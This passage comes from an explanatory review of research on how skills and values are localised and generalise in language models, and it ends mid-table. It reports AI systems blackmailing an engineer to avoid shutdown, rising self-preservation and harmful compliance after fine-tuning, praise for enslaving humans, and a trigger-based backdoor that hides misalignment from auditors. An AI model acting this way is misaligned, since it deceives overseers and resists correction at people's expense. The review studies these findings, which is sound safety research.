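An algorithm that sorted the tasks by overlap, without knowing their domains, produced the same four groups. In GPT-2, a much older model that couldn't do the reasoning tasks, language was separate from everything else, but the kinds of reasoning weren't separate from each other. The grouping therefore seems to depend on a model's ability to solve the problems, not just on their vocabulary.

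These results are good evidence for specialized neurons, but weaker evidence against general machinery. If each task had 1,000 top neurons, an overlap of 3.0 per cent would mean that two tasks from different domains shared about 58 of them. Two random sets would share about one. The method also selects neurons that behave differently on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. A neuron that helped the model keep track of the question in every problem, and was equally active on both sums, would score zero. So the study shows that the neurons specific to arithmetic are mostly separate from those specific to physics, but the model may still need a good deal of shared machinery for both.

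Skills within a domain can also be hard to tell apart. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) presents evidence that models use some of the same units to work out what people believe and what speakers imply. One way of choosing the units gave estimated effects about three or four times as large as the other two did, so conclusions about shared units can depend heavily on the examples researchers use to choose them.

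### Are experts really experts?

In many recent language models, each layer contains separate blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each word or word fragment. This design, called a mixture of experts, saves computation because most experts are idle at any moment. A reader might reasonably expect one expert to handle chemistry and another to handle law.

The developers of Mixtral, a model from December 2023 with eight experts in each layer, looked for experts that specialized by topic and found little sign of them. The router sent texts on biology and philosophy to the experts in similar proportions. It seemed to respond more to form, often sending the indentation in computer code to the same expert. OLMoE, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, had 64 smaller experts per layer, and some specialized strongly in code or scientific papers. How experts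 specialize therefore varies between models. Rossigneux (2026) points out in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that separating parts of a network doesn't guarantee that they acquire meaningful roles.

Large models share a lot between languages, although languages would be another natural place to divide a model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, and other features then produced the word in the right language. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The small networks that learned addition twice had separate inputs and room to spare, whereas a language model has to fit far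 more into its weights and so benefits more from reusing what it has learned.

### Does learning mathematics help with anything else?

If a model used the same machinery for mathematics and other reasoning, training it on mathematics might improve both. In 2025 Maggie Huan and colleagues compared more than 20 models given further training for reasoning. Most of the models that became good at mathematics gained little in other subjects.

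The training method strongly affected whether learning mathematics helped with other tasks. Huan and colleagues trained two copies of the same 14-billion-weight model on mathematics. One learned by supervised fine-tuning, reproducing worked solutions from a larger model. The other learned by reinforcement learning, writing its own solutions and getting a reward for correct answers. The reinforcement-learning copy also improved in other subjects, while the fine-tuned copy often got worse at tasks that needed no special reasoning. On those tasks, the fine-tuned copy's internal activity had also changed more than the other copy's.

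One explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens things the model already does, so it disturbs the model less. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that how much a model forgot depended on how far training had moved its answers from the original ones. Supervised fine-tuning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used correct answers chosen to stay close to the model's own. The advantage therefore seems to come from changing the model's behaviour less, rather than from reaching a general faculty of reasoning.

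Transfer also depends on the subject. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models with reinforcement learning in six areas. The models readily improved at mathematics, code and science, which are common in the text that models first learn from, when they trained on other subjects. To improve at logic puzzles, simulation or questions about tables, they mostly needed training in that same area. Perhaps the models already knew a lot of mathematics and only had to learn to use it, for instance by checking their work.

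Studies have found that training a language model on computer code can improve some abilities and harm others. In 2024 Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues reported that including code in a model's initial training improved its reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent, compared with training on text alone. Jackson Petty and colleagues found that a larger share of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured answers, but could harm grammar and knowledge of the world. Some of the harm may arise because more code leaves less room for other text.

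These results look more encouraging than those from studies of far transfer in people, where practice at chess or memory games does little for distant skills. But transfer alone doesn't show that two skills share a location. A model that learns to reread a question before answering may improve at both algebra and history, even if it uses different neurons for each. A lack of transfer doesn't show that two skills are separate either, since training may have improved only what is particular to one of them.

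### A general factor for machines

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, though the gains diminished with size.

In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had instead found that three factors fitted the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks better than one did: reasoning, comprehension, and core language modelling, which is roughly the ability to predict text. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because three factors can correlate with one another, and the number that researchers find depends partly on which tests and models they include.

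Later analyses also found that a few numbers summarise most scores. In 2024 Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that three components captured about 97 per cent of the variation in scores on a set of standard tests. In a 2025 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, the main component was general capability. Epoch nicknamed the next one "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it. Models with this profile were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics.

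None of these analyses shows that a model has a general reasoning module, because they compare models without looking inside them. A bigger budget lets developers train larger models on more and better text, which improves grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of history together, just as good health could improve unrelated abilities in people. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified versions of the same few originals, so 591 models provide much less independent evidence than 591 people would.

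Suppose that every model consisted of two entirely separate networks, one for grammar and one for arithmetic. Let each score be the sum of a contribution from the developer's budget, with a variance of 2, and an independent contribution from luck, with a variance of 1. Across models, the two scores would have a correlation of

2 ÷ (2 + 1) ≈ 0.67

We could still delete the grammar network from any of these models without changing a single sum.

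Factor analysis can also miss a shared component, even one that every skill depends on. If every model had the same component and it worked equally well in all of them, it would contribute nothing to the differences between their scores.

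## Does changing one value in an AI change the others?

Changing one value in a language model usually changes others too. For example, a model trained to write unsafe code may also start to recommend crimes. Good values can spread as well. How far a change spreads varies greatly between models and training methods, and nobody can yet predict it well.

### From unsafe code to enslaving humans

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security hole and no comment or warning. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code in more than 80 per cent of new programming tasks, as the researchers expected. But when asked harmless questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do as ruler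 of the world, it also sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, gave illegal advice or praised Nazi ideology. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning bad behaviour on unrelated matters after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

To measure the misalignment, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times and had another language model rate how harmful each answer was. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. Because the researchers had picked these eight questions by hand, they also tried 48 questions fixed in advance, and the rate on those was about 6 per cent. So most of the model's answers were still normal.

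When the user in the training data asked for insecure code, for instance for educational purposes, a model trained on the same code learned to write insecure code but did not become broadly misaligned. Preparing a faulty program for students betrays no one, unlike hiding a security hole in a client's program. Betley and colleagues suspect that whether misalignment spreads depends on what the assistant seems to intend as well as what it writes. This fits the persona selection model, in which training refines a character.

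Some kinds of bad behaviour did not spread. The insecure-code model usually still refused explicit requests for help with something harmful. The researchers also trained models to comply with such requests, and those models complied without becoming broadly misaligned. A model can therefore lose either its goodwill or its refusals without losing the other, which suggests that the two depend on at least partly different things.

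A change can also affect many values at once but appear only in a narrow set of situations. In one experiment, Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers, which produced many numbers like 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences. The resulting models were most misaligned when a question was formatted like the training examples. They also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. It became broadly misaligned only when the trigger was present, so an auditor who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

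### Has the model really turned bad?

Some answers that look misaligned have a more ordinary explanation. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) distinguish three things a model might do after training on risky financial advice. It might give risky advice to someone who asks about money, bring up money when asked an open question such as "What is your wish?", or become hostile to people in general. They argue that only the last should count as emergent misalignment.

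Hao and Andrews fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on several ordinary datasets and read the answers that the judge had marked as misaligned. A version trained to write fiction answered a novice diver's safety question with pages of surreal rambling. Another, trained on customer support, told a user that it was safe to put a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The rambling came from a style learned in training, and the outlet answer was apparently a factual error. When Hao and Andrews described the training data to the judge and told it to count only general misalignment, the rates fell. One of the original researchers replied that he had checked the judge by hand for GPT-4o, and that overcounting matters most when comparing models. That seems right. A factual error about outlets wouldn't explain why a model praises Nazi ideology, but one model could easily look twice as misaligned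 as another because it rambles more.

Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that average harmlessness scores could range from 73 to 99 out of 100, depending on the question. They also fine-tuned models on people's online answers to chemistry questions. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Fine-tuning may therefore undo some of a model's earlier safety training whatever the new data contain. This can't be the whole explanation, because Betley and colleagues found no similar misalignment in models they trained on secure code.

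If a network could easily learn bad financial advice and nothing else, some training schedule might find that solution. Zhang and colleagues tried several schedules for speeding up and slowing down learning. No run that learned the bad advice as well as the others behaved much better elsewhere. They tested only one model and one dataset, and a narrower solution may exist that their schedules didn't find.

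### Eight faults instead of one

A single rate of misalignment can't show which values have changed. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built EMERGE, a test that separately measures eight kinds of bad behaviour: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and flattery. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested the resulting 104 models on 3,202 items. When scoring each model, they excluded items on the same subject as its training data. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained control models on the same questions with good answers. The controls barely changed, so the bad answers caused most of the change in the other models.

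Some behaviours were common before fine-tuning and had less room to increase. The researchers allowed for this with the formula

shift = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A rise from 60 to 80 per cent therefore gives a shift of 0.5, and so does a rise from 0 to 50 per cent. These are the average shifts for each model:

| Model | All behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
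| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The models differ greatly, and size doesn't explain the differences. Ministral-3-14B also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of capability, so some of its apparently bad values may reflect lost capability. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but this may be weak evidence about its values. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Because of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design, LoRA could adjust attention in only 16 of its 64 layers.

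Gemma-4-31B is the most interesting case for anyone who hopes to change one value at a time. It became more deceptive, with a shift of 0.425, while its shifts for discrimination and invented facts were only 0.014 and 0.001. The formula exaggerates this contrast because deception was already common in every model, with starting rates of 46 to 70 per cent. If a model starts at 60 per cent, a shift of 0.425 takes it to 77 per cent. That is still a large change in one behaviour with little change in most of the others.

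Domingues and colleagues also put Betley's eight questions to all 104 models. They found 1,317 pairs of models with exactly the same misalignment rate on those questions. In a typical pair, the models differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they differed most, compared with 0.07 when the researchers tested the same model twice on different samples of items. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions but shifted discrimination by 0.18, which an auditor using only those questions would have missed.

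The single rate is still of some use, since its correlation with the average shift was 0.84. Models seem to become better or worse overall to some extent, though the particular faults vary a good deal. But the researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, and the comparison figure of 0.07 doesn't include differences between training runs, so some of the variation in faults may be due to chance.

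### How long answers can look like reform

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a misaligned model could recover and stay recovered. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage made the model broadly misaligned, as in earlier studies. In the second stage it seemed to recover after only 40 examples, and in the third it seemed to resist becoming misaligned again, as if the safe advice had restored its values and then protected them.

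However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the reformed model could be corrupted again. They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than people have claimed. Their results support this conclusion better for recovery than for the misalignment itself, which they reproduced before and after correcting the lengths. They also tested only one model and used mainly one dataset. But if answer length can make a model look morally reformed, studies that don't control for it may provide little evidence of how long a change in values lasts.

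### Raising 24 traits one at a time

Studies of emergent misalignment begin with something bad and look for other bad things. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, instead raised 24 traits one at a time and measured what happened to all the others. The traits include values such as cooperation, caring about the user and power-seeking, along with habits of thought such as overconfidence. They worked with three models: Qwen3.5-9B, its base model (the version before assistant training), and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. The experiment went as follows:

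1. For each trait, the researchers prepared at least 100 test questions. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the trait. The researchers removed or rewrote questions that also measured other traits.
2. They scored the original model on all 24 traits.
3. They raised one trait, A, in one of four ways. They told the model to show it, put eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuned the model on 50 examples, or used reinforcement learning with the trait's score as the reward.
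4. They scored the altered model on all 24 traits and calculated how much each had changed.
5. They did the same for the other traits and put the results in a table with a row for each trait they had raised and a column for each trait they had measured.

To calculate a change, they first stretched the scale near its ends. If s is the score for one answer, and σ is the standard deviation of the stretched scores for trait B, then

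level of B = average over questions of ln((s + 0.5) ÷ (100.5 − s)) ÷ σ

spillover from A to B = level of B after raising A − level of B before

On this scale, a rise from 90 to 95 counts about three and a half times as much as a rise from 50 to 55. The 24 entries on the table's diagonal show the intended changes, and the other 552 show spillover.

In 237 runs that moved the intended trait, the average size of the change in the other traits was typically 27 per cent of the intended change. If the researchers raised cooperation by 2, for example, we would expect the other traits to move up or down by about 0.54 on average. That sounds modest until one remembers that there are 23 other traits. By the measure of specificity that divides the effect on the target by the total effect, a typical run would score

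1 ÷ (1 + 23 × 0.27) ≈ 0.14

A method that changed only its target would score 1. The score depends on which traits are included, and some of these, such as power-seeking and self-preservation, were bound to move together. Random variation also inflates the score, because the average counts the size of each change regardless of direction, and the researchers did each run only once.

### Spillover that isn't about the value

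Some of the spillover is unrelated to the trait that the researchers raised. Hunter and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data designed to teach no particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this moved traits about half as far as typical spillover did. Whichever trait they raised by fine-tuning, this model tended to show less care for the user, refuse fewer harmful requests and claim more often to be sentient. It was moving back towards its base model, as if any further training undid some of what had made it an assistant.

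This drift is a large part of the effect. The researchers could predict how fine-tuning on one trait would change a second by averaging how fine-tuning on each of the remaining traits changed that second trait. These predictions correlated with the results at 0.58. An engineer who changed one value and saw five others change might therefore wrongly conclude that the six were closely connected.

Spillover also depended on the method used to raise a value. The correlation between spillover from fine-tuning and spillover from reinforcement learning on the same model was only 0.42, and between fine-tuning and instructions it was 0.58. If two values were simply tied together, raising one should move the other in much the same way whatever the method. The best predictor of fine-tuning's effects on one model was its effects on the other two, with a correlation of 0.71. This agreement may partly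 come from the training data, because all three models learned from the same 50 examples of each trait. Examples of cooperation inevitably show other things, such as a tone of voice or a level of confidence, and all three models could have learned these too.

The effects were also not always mutual. Fine-tuning for spitefulness raised power-seeking by 0.43, but fine-tuning for power-seeking raised spitefulness by only 0.12. Fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, while fine-tuning for narcissism left honesty and humility almost unchanged. If each trait were a fixed direction in the network's activations, and training only pushed the activations that way, the effect of one trait on another would depend on the angle between their directions, which is the same whichever trait is trained. One push could be stronger than the other, but that is unlikely to explain why some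 effects almost disappear when the traits are swapped. Training must usually do something more complicated than push activations in a single direction.

### When good traits raise bad ones

Even raising a harmless or admirable trait sometimes made a harmful one stronger. These were the largest such effects of fine-tuning, averaged over the three models. Each appeared in all three:

| Trait the researchers raised | Harmful trait that also rose | Change |
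|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | Self-preservation | 1.10 |
| Cooperation | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | Compliance with harmful requests | 0.65 |
| Cooperation | Punitiveness | 0.62 |
| Rule-based ethics | Self-preservation | 0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | Spitefulness | 0.56 |

Some of these changes make sense in hindsight. We might expect a character that claims to have feelings to mind being switched off, and a very cooperative one to help anybody with anything. But the models that became more cooperative also became less agreeable and showed less care for the user, the opposite of what we would expect from people. Drift may explain part of this. In Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuning on other traits raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.56 on average, so much of the 0.84 increase after fine-tuning on cooperation might have appeared anyway.

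Hunter and colleagues tested whether anybody could have predicted these effects. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the definitions and test questions and asked it to forecast the spillover from fine-tuning. Its best forecasts correlated with the results at about 0.35. Forecasts based on how traits go together in human personalities did about as well, at 0.32, and the models' predictions about themselves did worse, at around 0.24. Hunter and colleagues therefore recommend repeating safety tests after any fine-tuning, even when its purpose is harmless.

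### Do virtues come as a package?

Models that behave well in one respect tend to behave well in others. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour. Many scenarios put the model under pressure over several turns. In one, a user with a badly flawed business plan mentions having been through a startup accelerator, and the model has to stick to its criticism. A language model scored each performance from 1 to 5, and its scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

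Correlations between pairs of behaviours were positive in 95.3 per cent of cases. A general factor accounted for 60.2 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 7.8 per cent for the next factor. Scores on tests of mental ability follow the same pattern, and the general factor there is known as g. Petrova and Burden suggest that training a model in one virtue may therefore improve the rest, so developers might not have to work on each one separately.

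That doesn't follow, as they partly acknowledge. Suppose one company trains its model on many examples of honesty, privacy and resistance to manipulation, and another uses few examples of any of them. The first company's model will probably do better on all three, even if each set of examples improved only the virtue it targeted. The ranking fits this explanation well. Models from two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, take the top five places, and all three Mistral models are at the bottom. The 24 models also come from only nine developers, so they are far from independent.

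Capability also explains part of the pattern. Across the 19 models for which Petrova and Burden had capability data, capability and the general factor correlated at 0.72, so they share about half of their variation. More capable models may detect more often that a request is a trap. They may also just come from richer companies that can afford more safety training.

Self-preservation was the only behaviour that didn't fit. Its correlation with the general factor was −0.113, and Petrova and Burden suggest that it may even conflict with the other virtues. But with 24 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.4 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that a model's general score doesn't predict how it will behave when somebody threatens to shut it down, which is a serious problem for any plan to test a few virtues and assume the rest.

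Finding out whether virtues come together requires changing one and observing the others, as Hunter and colleagues did. The traits they studied fell into three groups rather than one. Power-seeking moved with narcissism and flattery. Agreeableness and caring about the user moved together, and in the opposite direction from punitiveness and spite. Honesty and humility moved with cooperation and rule-based ethics. The same groups appeared in all three models. The two studies measured different traits, so they don't directly contradict each other, but this experiment gives little support to the hope that improving one virtue will improve them all.

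### Teaching a model why

Some good values do spread to new situations. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI could avoid shutdown by blackmailing an engineer about an affair. Many models, including Anthropic's own, resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

The researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI had behaved well. Its rate of misconduct, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Training on answers in which the AI discussed its ethical reasons for behaving well, instead of merely ignoring the temptation, lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. Training on more of these answers lowered it to about 1 per cent.

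A very different set of examples worked just as well with about one twenty-eighth of the data. In each one, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Nobody threatened the AI, and it had no tools or tempting opportunities. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader audit than the models trained on cases like the test. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the last step of preparing the data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to match Anthropic's written principles for its character, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent.

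Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's principles and on fictional stories about AIs that behave admirably, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described difficult conversations. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning meant to make the model harmless.

Like the experiment with insecure code, these results suggest that reasons and motives affect how broadly a model applies what it learns. But they are weaker evidence that learning one good value leads a model to adopt others. The advice and documents covered many of Claude's principles at once, so a model that improved on several measures may have learned several values separately. The experiments do show that a value learned in one kind of situation can govern behaviour in a very different kind.

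Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on cases like those in the blackmail tests, and it almost never committed blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model that had not been trained on such cases. The training had therefore made a good score on the blackmail test a poor guide to the model's values in general. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct seems to have been tied to the Claude character.

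OpenAI has had less success with documents. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a model trained on texts about misaligned AIs before its final training behaved worse in situations close to those in the texts. The effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and it did not appear in more realistic tests. Texts about well-behaved AIs made no substantial difference on those tests either. These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's, but the two companies used different documents and different later training. Reinforcement learning that rewards harmlessness may preserve a good value that training in reasoning would erase.

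Earlier training can also determine which value a model learns from an example. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that received identical fine-tuning but ended up with different values, because they had previously trained on different documents about how they should behave. The same good deed can illustrate kindness or obedience, and the documents seem to help determine which one the model learns.

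By December 2026 Anthropic's researchers still considered the spread of good values unreliable. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had a similar experience with their first 10,000 dilemmas. They found better methods by trying many versions of the training data, but they still don't fully understand why those methods work.

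## Can values be found in particular parts of a language model?

Researchers can read value-related information from small parts of language models, and can change a model's behaviour by altering those parts. But nobody has yet found a small part that has little other function and that can be edited to change a value permanently. It is also often unclear whether the parts researchers have identified represent a model's own values or only its knowledge about values.

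### Heads for helpfulness and honesty

One way to look for values is to test a model's attention heads one at a time. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, did this in six models with 3 to 9 billion weights. They looked for heads linked to honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness, and also to three qualities of writing: coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality they took these steps:

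1. They collected questions with good and bad answers. For honesty they used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people to repeat common misconceptions. Each comes with several true and several false answers.
2. They gave the model a question together with one of the answers, and recorded every head's activations at the last word or word fragment.
3. They trained a separate probe for each head. The probe multiplies the head's activations by learned weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the answer is a good one.
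4. They tested the probes on answers they had held back, and ranked the heads by accuracy.

In Qwen3-8B, fewer than 3 per cent of heads had probes more than 80 per cent accurate for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness or coherence. The best heads for the three values, which Ma and colleagues call value heads, were mostly in the middle layers. These heads therefore do well on the reading test. But a head whose probe is 79 per cent accurate may carry almost as much information as one at 81 per cent.

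The researchers then tested whether the models need these heads. They multiplied the output of chosen heads by 0.001, which practically switches them off, and had another language model judge the answers. For this test they switched off the top 15 per cent of heads, far more than had passed the 80 per cent mark. These are the scores for Llama3.1-8B:

| Quality | All heads on | Top 15% off | Random 15% off |
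|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.77 |
| Honesty | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Coherence | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Complexity | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Verbosity | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Necessity is the share of the score that disappears when heads are switched off. It is 0.60 for the helpfulness heads and only 0.09 for random heads, so the helpfulness heads pass the change test convincingly. The honesty result is weaker. Necessity is 0.77 for the honesty heads, but switching off random heads causes a loss of 0.33, more than two-fifths as much.

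Fifteen per cent is also a large share of Llama3.1-8B's 1,024 heads, so the researchers switched off about 154. When they switched off only the top 10 per cent, helpfulness fell only to 0.71. Most of the drop came from switching off the next 5 per cent, whose probes were less accurate. If helpfulness were concentrated in the heads with the best probes, we would expect most of the drop to come from the top 10 per cent. Perhaps the heads do overlapping work, and the model stays helpful until too few of them are left.

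Switching off the heads for any one of honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness also affected the other two, because many heads ranked highly for more than one value. Ma and colleagues report that the model predicted ordinary text just as well with the heads off, but this result is hard to believe. On Wikipedia articles, Llama3.1-8B's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.14 whether every head was on, the value heads were off or random heads were off. Removing random heads had lowered the same model's honesty score by a third, so it should have changed the perplexity at least slightly. Perhaps the heads were still on during this test.

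The choice of heads can also depend on how researchers label their examples. For coherence, Ma and colleagues compared answers rated 4 out of 4 with answers rated 0 or 1. When they left out the answers rated 1, the new ranking of heads correlated at only 0.24 with the old one. Switching off the new top heads left coherence at 0.85, slightly higher than in the intact model. The helpfulness heads were much more stable.

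Strengthening the heads had smaller effects than silencing them. When the researchers steered the honesty heads of Yi-1.5-9B from false answers towards true ones, the model's share of honest answers rose from 62 to 69 per cent. In Llama3.1-8B, steering raised helpfulness from 85 to 86 per cent. The experiments didn't test whether these effects last.

### Honesty or truth?

The honesty heads probably have little to do with honesty, because TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true. If a model believes the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains and repeats it, the model is mistaken but honest. A salesman who believes the myth but denies it to close a deal is dishonest, even though what he says is true. The model that judged the answers could hardly detect this difference, since it had no access to the other model's beliefs.

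The probes were also trained on answers that the model had read but not written. They may therefore have identified attention heads used to recognise falsehoods, an ability that a dishonest model would need too.

A better experiment would give the model a reason to lie about things it normally gets right, then switch off the heads. If it lied more often but could still recognise the lies, the heads would probably have something to do with honesty.

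These results may be compatible with those of Wang and Veitch, who found that the best edits at random heads often made a model as truthful as edits at the heads that probes had picked. A model may normally rely on certain heads to avoid falsehoods, even if edits at many other heads can also change how truthful it is.

### Good deeds and good grammar

Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether language models distinguish between kinds of goodness, such as those of a good deed, a good sentence and a good watch. They wrote 17 sentences about actions that ranged from donating a kidney to a stranger to selling fake cancer drugs, and made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People and models rated all 68 sentences from −10 to 10, once for morality and once for grammar.

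People's moral and grammatical ratings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but in Qwen2.5-7B the correlation was 0.46. The model's grammar score was −3.77 for a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 for one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages.

The model's grammar ratings partly followed morality, but its moral ratings had a 0.97 correlation with people's, however bad the grammar was. Morality also distorted its ratings of economic value. In a second set of sentences, Cho and colleagues mentioned an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or expensive watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action, and at no more than 0.30 with the object's price.

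The correlation was still 0.40 when the researchers matched sentences for how predictable they were, so the first result can't be explained entirely by immoral and ungrammatical sentences both being unusual. Closed models and Qwen3-32B distinguished grammar from morality, though the small closed model GPT-5.4 nano still conflated morality and price.

Cho and colleagues could partly repair the confusion. They found a direction for morality by comparing activations on 48 sentences about good actions and 48 about bad ones. When they ablated this direction in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B, the model's grammar ratings moved closer to people's, and the correlation between its economic ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Moral information had therefore been interfering with the other judgments. What they call entanglement is at least partly separable, because ablating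 one direction can reduce the interference and leave most of the judgment intact.

Ordinary ablation, which subtracts the direction once, gave unreliable results, so the researchers subtracted it twice, which reverses it. Even then, Qwen2.5-7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.68 with people's, down from 0.92. If this direction in one layer had carried all of the model's moral judgment, reversing it should have reversed the ratings. Other directions or layers must therefore carry much of the judgment too.

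The number of weights in a model had almost no correlation with entanglement, at 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price. Since we might expect larger models to have more room to keep different kinds of goodness apart, Cho and colleagues infer that entanglement doesn't come from superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. This inference isn't decisive, because a larger model may also represent more concepts and be just as crowded. The researchers suspect instead that people's many uses of the word "good" lead models to represent different kinds of goodness in similar ways. Models without any assistant training were also entangled, so that training can't be the only cause.

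A model can rate a deed as bad without tending to avoid it, so the experiment concerns moral knowledge more than values. It does suggest one reason why fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it bad in other ways. The model may already represent different kinds of badness in similar ways. The researchers plan to test this explanation.

### When "value" means the chance of success

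Some researchers use the word "value" for something that is not a preference at all. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) borrow it from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the reward to expect from it. Their reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so

value of a half-finished answer = probability that the finished answer will be correct

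A model could estimate its chance of solving a problem without caring whether it succeeds, just as a bookmaker can estimate every team's chances without supporting any of them.

Xu and colleagues trained a probe to predict success from the activations in one layer, then removed the inputs it relied on least. The probe stayed about as accurate with less than 1 per cent of its inputs. They call the remaining ones "value neurons". They also found "dopamine neurons", whose activity tracks how much the chance of success has just risen or fallen. In one example, a dopamine neuron's activity dropped sharply when the model made a logical mistake.

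Predictions based on the value neurons were only moderately good. They averaged 0.67 across four models and two sets of problems, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the length of the question alone scored 0.62.

Switching the neurons off had a much clearer effect. When the researchers switched off the top 1 per cent in the second layer of a model based on Qwen2.5-7B, its score on mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent. Switching off random neurons did no harm. On two tests of factual recall, losing the value neurons changed the score by less than 4 points, so the damage was fairly specific to reasoning.

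Xu and colleagues describe this evidence as preliminary. They may have selected neurons with unusually large activations, and switching those off could disrupt reasoning for reasons unrelated to reward. Even if the neurons track success, nobody has shown that the model aims at it. The researchers improved accuracy by using the dopamine neurons to choose among four possible next steps, but their own program made the choice, not the model.

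### Having a value and acting it out

If a user tells a model to care about tradition, it will write as though it does. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, asked whether a model uses the same mechanisms to express a value when instructed to as when unprompted. They studied ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including benevolence, power, security and tradition.

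Researchers collected 26,334 questions people had asked chatbots and had models answer each one twice, once without instructions and once with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. Another model sorted the answers by whether they expressed that value. For each value, the researchers compared the average activations on answers that expressed it with those on answers that didn't. This gave an intrinsic direction from the answers without instructions and a prompted direction from the answers with them.

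The two directions overlapped but were not the same. Han and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B with each of them and had it fill in a questionnaire about its values, with answers on a six-point scale. They also removed from each direction whatever it had in common with the other. These are the average increases over five languages:

| Direction | Increase in the value's score |
|---|---|
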